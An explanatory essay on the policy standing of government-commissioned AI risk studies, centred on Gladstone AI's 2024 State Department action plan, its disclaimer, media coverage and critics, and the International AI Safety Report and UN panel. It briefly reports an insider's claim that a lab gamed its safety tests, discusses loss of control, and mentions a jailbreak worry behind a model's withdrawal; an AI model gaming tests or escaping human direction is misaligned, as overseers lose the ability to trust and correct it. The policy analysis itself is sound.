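# Government-commissioned AI risk studies: what standing their findings have in policy

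## What a government-commissioned AI risk study is, and what its disclaimer says

A government-commissioned AI risk study is a report on the dangers of artificial intelligence that a public body requests, and usually pays for, without agreeing to adopt its conclusions. Several of the best-known reports on AI risk since 2023 are of this kind. Politicians and journalists cite them, sometimes as the government's opinion and sometimes as a private party's. The reports usually carry a disclaimer stating that the views in them belong to the authors and not to the body that commissioned or supported the work.

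*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) is one example of a government-commissioned AI risk study. Gladstone AI, an American company, prepared it for the United States Department of State and dated it 26 February 2024. Harris, Harris and Beall compare the risks of advanced AI with those of weapons of mass destruction and see "a clear and urgent need for the U.S. government to intervene". Their proposals include a new federal regulator with licensing powers. According to a notice on the first page, the authors' views "do not reflect the views" of the State Department or of the United States Government.

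A government paid for a report that calls for urgent action, but the report opens with a notice that the government does not endorse it. Whether the report is an official warning, a private opinion or something in between depends partly on who wrote it and what obligations officials have toward such a report. It also depends on the notice, which disclaims less than many readers suppose.

### Five kinds of author

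The agency describes the work it wants, and the contractor hands over documents called deliverables. Gladstone worked this way; its report's bibliography lists an earlier "Deliverable 2", a survey of AI technologies by the same three authors. A contractor holds no office, and the relationship can end once the work is delivered, because the officials who ordered it have no general duty to keep listening to the contractor.

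An advisory committee lasts longer. It is a group of outside experts that a law or an official sets up to advise, without power to decide. The State Department has one for arms control and related questions, the International Security Advisory Board. In October 2023, four months before the date on Gladstone's report to the same department, the board issued a report on what AI means for arms control, nonproliferation (keeping the most dangerous weapons from spreading) and checking that states keep to their treaties. The department appoints the board's members and can put new questions to them, which gives the board a recognised place in government that Gladstone never had, but the members still do not speak for the department.

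An international expert panel works for many governments at once. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, world leaders asked for a shared base of evidence on general-purpose AI. One result is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the panel that advises him. The report has no single client, but the British government comes closest. Its AI Security Institute supplies part of the secretariat, and the Crown owns the text.

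Governments also employ technical staff who publish research. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has a science service called the Joint Research Centre, whose researchers write technical reports on AI and many other subjects. These researchers do not make the Commission's policy, and their conclusions about, for example, how well a test of AI models works do not bind the commissioners. Findings are easiest to mistake for policy in this case, because the researchers and the policymakers work for the same institution.

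The fifth author is a parliamentary committee, whose reports are not government-commissioned. In a parliamentary system, "the government" means the ministers and their departments, while a committee of legislators chooses its own subjects and often sets out to criticise what the ministers have done. Its reports belong in the comparison because newspapers describe them in much the same words as commissioned studies ("a report has found"), and because in some countries ministers must respond to them, though they need not respond to a contractor's report.

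These kinds of author overlap. The *International AI Safety Report* has an independent writing team, but civil servants help run the process. An advisory committee may hire a contractor to do its analysis. Still, the kind of author is the first thing to establish about any study, because it mostly determines the recipients' duties, which depend very little on how alarming the findings are.

### Four things that "binding" can mean

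Strictly, a finding or recommendation is binding if it creates a legal obligation to act as it directs. People also use the word more loosely, and much of the disagreement over what a study "commits" a government to comes from confusing four different situations. To distinguish them, suppose an expert study recommends that nobody be allowed to train a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day) without a licence.

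If the recommendation is legally binding, ministers have to set up the licensing scheme even if they think it's a bad idea, and a court could order them to do so.

Under a duty to give reasons, ministers may reject the advice, but the law requires them to explain why. A court can check that they gave an explanation and perhaps whether it is coherent. Ministers still make the decision, but the duty makes it harder for them to depart from the advice.

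A duty to reply is a weaker requirement, under which the government must publish an answer to each recommendation within a set time. The answer can be a refusal, such as "We do not plan to introduce licences", and often a general statement that the government takes the issue seriously also counts.

In the last situation, a report creates only political pressure, and no rule obliges anyone to act on it. Opposition politicians and journalists can keep asking why the government ignored its own experts, and an official who already wants a licensing scheme can cite the report to colleagues who don't. A contractor's report such as Gladstone's ordinarily has only this kind of force.

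A duty to reply and a duty to give reasons both lead to a written explanation, but different events trigger them. Under a duty to reply, a government must respond in writing when a report arrives, even if it plans to do nothing about the subject, and it can meet the duty in full without changing any policy. A duty to give reasons applies only when the government makes a decision. A government that makes no decision on licensing may therefore never have to justify itself under that duty, unless another law forces it to decide by a certain date.

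A further distinction, between recommendations and findings, applies to all four. A government can carry out a recommendation, but a finding, which is a statement of what is the case, can only be accepted, disputed or relied on. The *International AI Safety Report* contains findings and, as Bengio and colleagues state, no specific policy recommendations, so it gives ministers nothing to carry out. Findings can still acquire legal force indirectly. If a statute requires a regulator to act whenever a risk passes some level, and the regulator accepts an expert finding that the risk has passed it, the regulator must act even though the finding contains no recommendation.

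A study's legal force comes from the rules around it, not from its disclaimer. If a statute requires officials to explain a departure from expert advice, a disclaimer on the title page does not release them from that duty, and removing the disclaimer would not create the duty where no such statute exists. The disclaimer's effect is political, because it limits what people can truthfully claim the government has said.

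### Who disowns what

The notices on AI studies differ in what they disclaim and on whose behalf, although they look alike at a glance.

| Study | Author | What the notice denies | On whose behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues, 2024 | Contractor | That the authors' views reflect the government's | The State Department and the United States Government |
| International Security Advisory Board, October 2023 | Advisory committee | That the views are official positions | The State Department and the rest of the United States Government |
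| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | International expert panel | That the report necessarily represents anyone's views | The Chair, every individual writer and adviser, and the supporting governments |
| Joint Research Centre reports, in the form long used | Technical staff | That the science implies a policy position | The European Commission |

The notices of the advisory board and the Joint Research Centre state that the document is not an official position. That is a clear-cut matter, and it can be true even if every official agrees with every page. The other two notices disclaim views, which is harder to do accurately because a department may agree with half of a report or have no opinion yet.

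The *International AI Safety Report* has the broadest disclaimer. Its notice states that the report does not represent the views even of its Chair, Yoshua Bengio, and then that he has "ultimate responsibility" for it. These statements are compatible because the report is a synthesis of existing research. A team of over 30 people wrote it, with advice from many more, and no sentence in it has to match the private opinion of any one of them. Bengio is responsible for making sure the summary is fair, which does not require him to believe every theory it describes.

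The wording is useful to governments because a country that nominates a member to the advisory panel might worry that readers will take the nominee's name as the country's endorsement of the report. Bengio and colleagues address this in the disclaimer and again beside the list of countries, where they state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy.

A government endorses a study, in the strict sense, when it publicly states that it accepts the findings or recommendations as its own. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in the Indian government, each wrote a foreword to the same report recommending it to policymakers. Narayan praised the analysis as robust and called the report "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders". But neither minister wrote that his government accepts its contents on, for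 example, biological weapons or loss of control, so the forewords do not justify citing the report as the position of Britain or India.

### Where the American wording comes from

The disclaimer on Gladstone's first page follows a long-standing practice in American government contracting. The closest parallels come from the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), for decades the country's foreign-aid agency. USAID's *Acknowledgement and disclaimer* (1991), a standard contract clause, requires contractors to acknowledge the agency prominently in any publication it funds and to state that the authors' views "do not necessarily reflect" its own.

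The Department of Defense adopted a similar rule four years later. Clause 252.235-7010 of its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), is titled *Acknowledgment of Support and Disclaimer* (1995) and was still in force in May 2026. It requires contractors to name the agency and the contract number in anything they publish from the work, and to state that any "opinions, findings and conclusions or recommendations" are the authors' own and "do not necessarily reflect the views" of the contracting agency. Articles in scientific journals need the acknowledgement but not the disclaimer, presumably because readers are unlikely to mistake them for statements by the department.

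The Defense clause names findings as well as recommendations, which rules out an argument that most disclaimers leave open. Because those disclaimers mention only "views", someone could argue that a measured result is not a view and that the agency therefore endorses it.

Gladstone's notice follows USAID's wording for contractors' reports almost word for word. An edition of USAID's *Graphic Standards Manual* from before 2016 prescribes text for the cover of any contractor's report, stating that the publication "was produced for review by" the agency and that "it was prepared by" whoever wrote it. The manual also prescribes a title-page disclaimer about "the author's views expressed in this publication". The same phrases appear in the same order on Gladstone's first page, with the State Department in place of USAID. Only the phrase that makes the contents "the responsibility of the authors"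 is missing from the manual. It seems to be modeled on USAID's *Marking*, the federal regulation on aid grants, which requires a grant recipient to print that "the contents are the responsibility of" the recipient.

Neither the manual nor the regulation explains how the text reached a State Department contract. USAID's marking rules did not govern the State Department, which has its own policy, and USAID had by then replaced the 2005 edition with a new manual (USAID, 2016). Somebody probably reused a familiar form, but that is a guess based on the similar wording, and Gladstone's first page does not show whether the company or the department supplied the text.

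Gladstone's notice reads "do not reflect", without the "necessarily" that appears in the 1991 clause, the Defense clause, the old manual and the grant regulation. The word also appears in Tetra Tech's *Participant Survey Summary Report* (2024), a survey of water projects in Central Asia that the USAID contractor published seven months after Gladstone's report, and in the electronic magazines that the U.S. Department of State used to publish for readers abroad.

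Taken literally, the two wordings differ greatly. "Do not necessarily reflect" is compatible with the government agreeing with all, some or none of a report, while "do not reflect" could mean that the government disagrees with it. Disagreement seems an unlikely meaning in the case of Gladstone's report. Its summary contains many statements that no official would have a reason to reject, such as that leading AI companies have openly declared their intention to build human-level systems. The notice also describes the report as produced "for review", so disagreement would mean that the State Department had decided against the recommendations before reviewing them.

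The disclaimer is more sensibly read as saying that the report does not express the government's views, whatever those views are. On that reading, the absence of "necessarily" changes little, and the notice is close to the advisory board's denial of official status. A critic who quotes "do not reflect" as proof that the government rejected Gladstone's warnings is relying heavily on the absence of a word that the drafter may simply have left out.

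### What the notice does, and for whom

A disclaimer lets authors disagree with the client. Gladstone's report recommended a new regulator, criminal and civil liability for harm from AI, and controls on the supply chain of advanced AI. A department that had to answer for those proposals would have wanted to negotiate them line by line before publication, and other departments would have wanted to do the same. If the views are the authors' alone, the report can be published with its recommendations intact.

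Agencies value this distance too, and USAID acknowledged in its rules that its name on a study can reduce readers' trust. Federal law required the agency to mark what it paid for as American aid. Its contractors could not put their own logos on project materials, and they had to draw up publicity plans, which could use the release of research findings to credit the American people. Yet USAID's *ADS Chapter 320 Branding and Marking* (2022) allows officials to leave the agency's mark off a study or a set of policy recommendations where the mark would "diminish the credibility" of findings that people must see as independent. The regulation on grants makes the same exception.

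A disclaimer cannot prove that the authors were independent. The agency chose them, wrote their instructions and may have commented on drafts, and the wording on the title page is the same however much or little the agency interfered.

The disclaimer mainly benefits the agency by leaving the decision in its hands. A study is delivered on the contract's schedule, often long before officials have decided what they think of it or consulted anyone else. Without a disclaimer, publication could look like acceptance, and a later refusal would look like a change of mind. Some of Gladstone's proposals were outside the State Department's power in any case. Only Congress can create the kind of regulatory agency that Harris and colleagues wanted, and they addressed that part of the plan to Congress.

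The notice also protects officials from having the report's words attributed to them, which matters more for a foreign ministry than for most departments. Gladstone's plan included an international AI agency to monitor and verify safeguards, and supply controls to be run with allies. A foreign diplomat who read those proposals under the State Department's name might take them for an opening offer, and the disclaimer makes clear that they are not. Without it, an opponent in Congress might also hold the administration to a contractor's figures. American notices tend to mention the United States Government as well as the agency because neither a single department nor its contractor can speak for the whole government.

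A standard disclaimer carries almost no information about the particular study it appears on, though people often read it as a rejection or a polite warning that the work is poor. A contractor who signs an agreement containing the Defense clause accepts the disclaimer before writing the study and will print it whether the work is good or bad, so it is not ordinarily a judgment of the work. The same text also appears on studies of unrelated subjects. Tetra Tech's survey on water management carries a disclaimer, which does not mean that the American government rejected the answers of Central Asian farmers. The Appraisal Subcommittee (2025), a federal body concerned with real estate appraisal, also requires a disclaimer on publications from its grants.

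The regulation on aid grants requires the disclaimer only for material "in which the content has not been approved by USAID". On a grant recipient's report, the notice therefore means that nobody at the agency approved the text. The old manual's rule for contractors required the disclaimer on the title page of every publication by an outside author, whether or not the agency had approved it. Two reports could therefore carry almost identical notices even if the agency had approved only one, and a reader would need to know which rule applied to tell them apart.

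Readers have to judge the study's quality by its evidence, its reviewers, and what its authors concede, rather than by the government's notice. Harris and colleagues wrote that some of their recommendations "may be flawed" and that experts in the relevant fields should vet them, a concession that does not appear in the notice.

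## The Gladstone report: from a State Department contract to the headlines

### How the commission came about

The idea for the Gladstone study came from outside the State Department. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone AI, had been briefing American officials on the risks of AI since 2021. In TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the first press account of the report, they recalled that officials at the early briefings thought the risks significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. Late in 2021 the brothers found a State Department office that took the subject on, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams already worked on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

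Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, who was then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau before it invited bids in October 2022 for a report that could inform a decision on whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won, and according to public records the bureau commissioned the report in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, under a $250,000 contract. The bureau had therefore heard the case for concern from the people it then paid to examine it. This makes the commission weak evidence that officials had become worried independently, though it was not improper, since a small office will often learn about a new subject from specialists who later bid to study it. TIME later asked the department what it had decided about the list of risks and got no reply.

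Gladstone was a four-person company. The Harrises had run an AI start-up, and Beall had been head of AI policy at the Department of Defense, according to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*. In VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, Jeremie Harris described the firm's purpose as giving the government technical advice "independent of big tech or groups with ideological biases". Beall left to start a super PAC, a political fund that may raise unlimited sums, and launched it the day the report came out. He wanted Congress to pass AI safety legislation by the end of 2024. His campaign made the report easier to dismiss as advocacy, though it does not affect whether the findings are true.

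Gladstone spent thirteen months on the 247-page action plan, delivered it to the State Department on 26 February 2024, and released it to the public on 11 March.

### A ceiling on training, licences and closed weights

Harris and colleagues divided their plan into five "lines of effort", so that quick measures by the executive branch would allow time for slower ones. Within one to three years, the executive would set up an AI Observatory to follow the technology, impose interim safeguards on developers, and control the supply chain of advanced AI. It would also train officials, agree on warning signs, draw up contingency plans for AI accidents, and fund safety research and standards. Four or more years out, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to license developers, and would pass a liability law. The last line of effort would extend the safeguards to other countries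 through treaties and an international agency.

Most of the controversy concerned three proposals. Harris and colleagues wanted Congress to make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. They expected this ceiling, which the new agency would set, to slow the race between developers. The agency could raise it once evidence showed the best systems to be safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. The agency would also set a lower threshold, above which companies would need permission to train and deploy a model. Third, they said the authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing publication of the weights of powerful models, with prison as a possible penalty. Weights are the learned numbers inside a model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

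Harris and colleagues decided where a ceiling should lie by using what they call the AI breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best one in existence. Their worked example aims for 18 months to train an equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-4, on worst-case assumptions. Training a model of a given kind takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, so an actor with less hardware needs longer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review of the report (Mowshowitz (2024), *On the Gladstone Report*), cites an outside estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4. Spread over 18 months, or about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, that is 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. About 450 of Nvidia's H100 chips could deliver this if they ran continuously at their rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second. This is only a rough illustration, not Harris and colleagues' own calculation,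 because chips run well below their rated speed in real training and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. It still shows how strict the example was, since a reader who commented on Mowshowitz's review said that Meta alone had 350,000 such chips.

The example regime sorts models into tiers. By Mowshowitz's account, the second tier starts at 10²³ operations and the third, where a developer would have to protect the weights, at 10²⁴. A score of 70 per cent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, could also put a model in the third tier. The fourth tier starts at 10²⁵ and covers models that Harris and colleagues considered too risky to develop for now. On the estimate above, GPT-4, released a year before the report, would already have been in the fourth tier. TIME instead described the illustrative ceiling as just above the level of GPT-4. On either account, the plan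 would have capped training runs at roughly the size the largest had already reached.

### What two hundred conversations can show

Mowshowitz agreed with most of the report's account of the danger and thought its arguments sound but familiar. The new material came from Harris and colleagues' interviews with more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, at cloud companies and safety organisations, and at the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris explained the selection in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, saying that the firm knew who the field's main contributors were and had already spoken to many of them. It approached company leaders and sceptics of AI risk as well as worried researchers. It also held workshops at which government experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for faults in its analysis and recommendations.

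This is a reasonable way to collect informed opinion, but people whom the interviewers know or seek out are not a random sample of AI workers, so their answers cannot show how common a worry is in the industry. The authors did not present the answers as percentages. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* gives examples of the concerns they reported. One person at an unnamed company was concerned about what the authors called its "lax approach to safety". Another feared that their employer could not contain an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most tasks at least as well as a human. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one unnamed laboratory's practices judged that the laboratory was gaming its safety tests.

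Jeremie Harris told TIME that Gladstone had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted the direction their employers were taking. If so, worried employees had more reason to talk to Gladstone than contented ones did. Mowshowitz called the quotations "anecdata" and pointed out that a sceptic could assume the three people quoted in one passage were the three most worried out of 200. He wanted to know what share of those interviewed thought their laboratory was unprepared.

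Gladstone AI had good reason to keep its sources anonymous, since many of them expected to lose influence at work if they spoke out publicly. But an outsider cannot put an anonymous complaint to the right company, or tell whether two complaints concern the same company. Some of the later anecdotes were also third-hand. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) about an insider who had relayed a conversation between an AI worker and a security official. The interviews do establish that some people with inside knowledge had serious fears and would describe them in private. That is a reason for a government with powers of inspection to investigate further, but it is far from a measurement of the risk.

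The report's most quotable number is also weakly supported. The firm asked some technical staff for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, reported for CNN that the answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, and that the report described them as informal and probably subject to significant bias. Krietzberg, in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, reported that Harris later admitted that only "5-10" people had answered and that the 20 per cent was something of an outlier. The question was also vague. Mowshowitz wondered whether it would cover an election that AI helped to swing, since the effects might be global and irreversible without being catastrophic.

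On loss of control, the possibility that an advanced system escapes human direction, Harris and colleagues conceded that "there is no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI will behave dangerously, and noted that there is none that it will behave safely either. They argued instead from theory and from experiments on weaker systems, an approach they said has "significant limitations".

### From the first page to the headline

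TIME published its article on 11 March 2024 under a headline that ended "Government-Commissioned Report Says". The writer quoted the notice from the report's first page in the same paragraph as the price of the contract, but he applied it to the report's "recommendations", when it covers all the authors' views. A reader could conclude that the State Department had disowned the proposals but endorsed the account of the danger.

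CNN's headline ended "State Dept.-commissioned report warns", and Egan asked the department about the report. Other outlets shortened the attribution further. The conservative blog Hot Air's post *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* drew on a Fox Business story that credited TIME. The headline of radio station WIOD's web page *State Dept* began "State Dept: AI Poses". The hardware site TweakTown included "US government warns" in its article's URL.

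| Outlet | Wording | Author, according to the article | Disclaimer in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | "Government-Commissioned Report Says" | Gladstone | Quoted |
| CNN (Egan) | "State Dept.-commissioned report warns" | Gladstone | Given in an official's words |
| Hot Air | "Govt. Report Warns" | Gladstone | None |
| WIOD | "State Dept: AI Poses" | The State Department | None |
| TweakTown | "US government warns" (page address) | Not named; "US State Department report" | None |

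These five cases are only illustrations, so they do not show how often journalists dropped the disclaimer. Other outlets kept the word "commissioned", including the insurance trade publication Claims Journal in *AI is Creating New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). World News Group's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI* names a particular president's administration as the client. The web address of a CDO Magazine article includes "US govt-authorized report", which suggests that the government approved the report as well as paid for it.

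Hot Air's headline drops the word "commissioned", which makes the government appear to be the report's author, although the article below it attributes the study to Gladstone. WIOD's text wrongly states that the State Department "compiled the report". The station's wording closely follows TIME's and includes the contract's date and value, so whoever wrote it had probably seen the paragraph in which TIME quoted the disclaimer.

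Calling the report "commissioned" does not replace the disclaimer, because readers may reasonably suppose that a government agrees with what it paid for. For example, Control AI, a campaigning nonprofit, told Krietzberg that it was "heartening to see this taken seriously at the highest levels", although senior officials had not said what they thought of the report. Mowshowitz was more careful, writing that the government report might give someone new to the subject "social permission" to take the arguments seriously.

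### What officials said, and what Gladstone told Congress

The State Department did not answer TIME's requests for comment, but an official confirmed to Egan the same week that the department had commissioned the report as part of its continuing assessment of how AI fits its goal of protecting American interests. The official stressed that the report does not represent the government's views. White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson responded by praising President Biden's executive order on AI and urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. In the remarks Egan quoted, she neither accepted nor rejected anything in the report.

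In June the department gave The Washington Times a fuller answer. It said Gladstone's work "is just one of many sources we and the interagency may reference", using officials' term for the departments acting together. It also mentioned "differing views in the AI community on the nature and urgency of risk". The department did not promise to use the report and took no position on its main claim. The newspaper printed this statement only after describing Gladstone's team as "U.S. government-backed researchers" and their inquiry as carried out "in coordination with the State Department", which suggested more official support than the department had expressed.

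Three days before that article, on 6 June 2024, Gladstone had published a policy guide for Congress. In the press release, Gladstone AI (2024) presented its action plan as the first plan for making advanced AI safe that the American government had commissioned. It described the guide as a distillation of the plan "commissioned by the U.S. State Department", and Edouard Harris called the plan "our State Department-commissioned Action Plan". These statements were true, but the release did not mention that the views in the plan were not the department's.

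The guide called on Congress to hold open hearings on licensing and liability and to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Whistleblower protection is not among the measures in the action plan's executive summary, so the prestige of the State Department commission was now helping to promote a proposal that was not prominent in the study. beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, a post on a research blog, carries an earlier description of the plan, apparently the firm's own, that calls it "government-wide". This presumably means that the plan assigns work to many departments, but a congressional aide reading quickly might think that many departments had agreed to it.

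A legislator who learned of the report through the guide would have seen that the State Department commissioned it, but not the first-page disclaimer that limits the authority this lends. Gladstone had no obvious duty to repeat the disclaimer in its own advertising, and contractors naturally mention important clients.

### Critics and the authors' answers

Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME, based on a summary of the proposal, that he thought the compute ceiling was "extremely unlikely to be adopted by the United States government". He explained that existing policy used compute thresholds to trigger reporting and closer monitoring, and did not make any training run illegal. He thought only "some kind of exogenous shock" was likely to change that.

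Mowshowitz supported a system of tiers but thought the thresholds far too low, and said that applying them would mean "going actively backwards". He would have started the restrictions on weights at 10²⁵ operations at the lowest, and more realistically at 10²⁶, the level at which Biden's executive order required reports. The lowest threshold he considered sane for a ban was 10²⁷. He also found no reply in the report to what he regards as the best arguments against regulation, which are that governments tend to regulate badly and that large companies learn to turn the rules to their advantage.

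Someone replied on the report's behalf that all its numerical thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". They added that the field moves so fast that any fixed number would soon be out of date, and that the report includes several notices to that effect. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that the warning needed to appear wherever a reader might see the numbers alone, because people would treat them as proposals anyway. His point could also apply to the disclaimer on the first page, since in both cases the authors or their client had printed a limit on how to read the text, but readers saw the text without it.

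A ceiling on compute also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, since developers can train equally capable models with fewer operations. One of Mowshowitz's readers concluded that the ceiling must start very low, perhaps below GPT-4. Another replied that a legal limit would push researchers to find more efficient methods. Harris and colleagues had seen this problem and suggested that the new agency might explore blocking publication of efficiency research, while conceding that this could hurt American industry and prove unworkable.

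On open weights, Allen sympathised with the worry but doubted that American law could reach far enough. "Would that just mean that the open source community would move to Europe?" he asked. Edouard Harris called the proposal "an extremely challenging recommendation to make" and told TIME that the authors had spent a long time looking for an alternative. They were persuaded because a user with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and a company cannot take back weights once it has published them. Harris did not address the point about Europe in TIME, though the plan's proposals for controls with allies partly address it.

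David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that he saw both "a lot of hype" and real threats. He liked the five lines of effort, especially their attention to supply chain security, but doubted that AGI was near. His reaction was common enough among the report's readers to matter for its use in policy, because a person can accept a recommendation for better security without accepting the finding about extinction that made the headlines.

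The authors allowed for such selective use. They admitted that some recommendations might be flawed and needed vetting by specialists, called the details "semi-flexible," and wrote that existing offices could do some of the work they had assigned to new ones.

### The proposals and the government's record

Some later measures resemble Gladstone's proposals, but that is poor evidence that the report influenced them. The federal requirement that developers report safety tests came from Biden's executive order of October 2023, four months before Gladstone delivered its report. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) listed the order's results a year after it was issued, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

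U.S. export policy on AI changed direction when Trump succeeded Biden. A week before Biden left office, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a new worldwide licensing rule for AI chips and model weights. The think tank CNAS (2025) recounts that the Trump administration rescinded the rule. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) turned to promoting American AI abroad.

Other measures had their own immediate causes. In June 2026, Anthropic took the model Claude Fable 5 offline after a letter from the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it. In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) linked the letter to a worry about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

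The US government came closest to licensing without the agency that Harris and colleagues wanted Congress to create. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration made government approval a formal practice when it cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for wide release. That approval covered the release of a finished model, whereas Gladstone's licence would have applied before training began. Congress had not settled on a law, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) described Washington in June 2026 as "searching for a federal approach". On open weights, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, had recommended a slower course than Gladstone's.

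Allen's prediction had held. None of these measures made a training run illegal because of its size.

| Gladstone's proposal | What the US government had done by late 2026 | Account |
|---|---|---|
| A legal ceiling on training compute | Set no ceiling. From 2023 to early 2025 it required developers of the most powerful systems to report training plans, large computing clusters and test results | White House |
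| A new agency to license developers | Created no such agency. In mid-2026 it asked OpenAI to begin GPT-5.6 with a limited preview, then allowed a broad launch | Center for American Progress |
| Limits on publishing powerful models' weights | Received advice to collect evidence and compare it with set thresholds before deciding on restrictions | NTIA |
| Controls on the AI supply chain | Issued a three-tier export rule for chips and weights in January 2025, then rescinded it | Carnegie Endowment; CNAS |
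| Interim safeguards, then a permanent law | Issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, while a bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act, was in draft | Khan |

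## Who writes and who approves the text

How easily a government can distance itself from a report depends partly on what its officials did before publication. The State Department could easily disown Gladstone's action plan, but a government would find it harder to disown a report if its delegates had negotiated every sentence.

The main international reports on AI fall between these two cases. The International AI Safety Report and the first report of a new United Nations panel were both influenced by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate science since 1988. The IPCC's summaries have standing with governments because governments approve the wording, a step that neither AI report includes.

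### The International AI Safety Report: comments without a veto

According to the chair's statement of 2 November 2023, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support the development of a report on frontier AI, and Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the way the IPCC was set up had inspired the idea, and that every country had committed to nominate experts. No country promised to accept the findings of the report, which had not yet been written.

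The rules followed three months later, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The Chair chooses the writers and sets the scope. An advisory panel of government nominees meets at least twice to comment on drafts, and the secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits. The Chair and secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus, but the Chair makes the final decision on everything, including "wording in the final version". Panel members see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. No government votes on the text or signs it.

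Those rules covered only the first report and were due for review before any other. A UK government summary updated in July 2025 still provides for noting dissent. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar sequence for the 2026 edition, in which outside specialists read early drafts, and then senior advisers, the panel, and reviewers from industry and civil society read a consolidated draft. The writers used the comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the content.

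When the British government published the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it made the stronger claim that there had been "no industry or government influence over the content". That is hard to reconcile with a procedure in which government nominees are invited to comment and a secretariat inside a British government institute advises the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. Some of the nominees are also close to their governments. The UK government's list of members shows that Canada's nominee was the country's Chief Science Advisor, while Brazil's was a university professor. The rules do support a narrower claim, that no government had a veto. The ban on policy recommendations, which dates from the first set of rules, also lowered the stakes, since no government had to worry that the report would urge it to adopt a law it opposed.

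### What the United States withheld in 2026

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report named the United States Department of Commerce among its supporters, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries. Bengio told TIME (*U.S. Withholds Support From Major International AI Safety Report*, February 2026) that the Americans had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He also said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The Commerce Department did not answer TIME's questions, so it remained unclear whether officials disliked the contents or were avoiding international agreements. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. TIME judged the refusal to sign largely symbolic.

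The published procedures don't mention countries signing the report. A country backed it by nominating an expert, letting that expert comment, and appearing on the list. The UK government also expected panel members to "share and promote the findings" at home, but they could do this without agreeing with them. The United States had therefore accepted no findings in 2025 that it could take back in 2026, and its refusal to sign doesn't show that it thought any findings were false. American officials who want to dismiss the report no longer have to explain why their government is listed in it, but they would still have trouble claiming that nobody in Washington knew it was coming, because the government had commented on drafts.

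Even people close to the project have overstated its backing. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) credited the first full report with "the endorsement of 30 nations". The 2026 edition, which Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write, carries a disclaimer that rules out that interpretation.

### The UN panel: governments choose the members

The United Nations created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year. The panel may therefore assess how well a policy works but may not tell states to adopt it. Its mandate excludes military AI.

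States argued over how much control they should have over the UN's AI panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to guide the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. In the resolution, states kept control of the panel's membership and calendar but gave themselves no power to approve its text.

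An open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General, who ran the call, recommended 40 of them to the Assembly. No more than two of the 40 could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. They serve for three years in a personal capacity.

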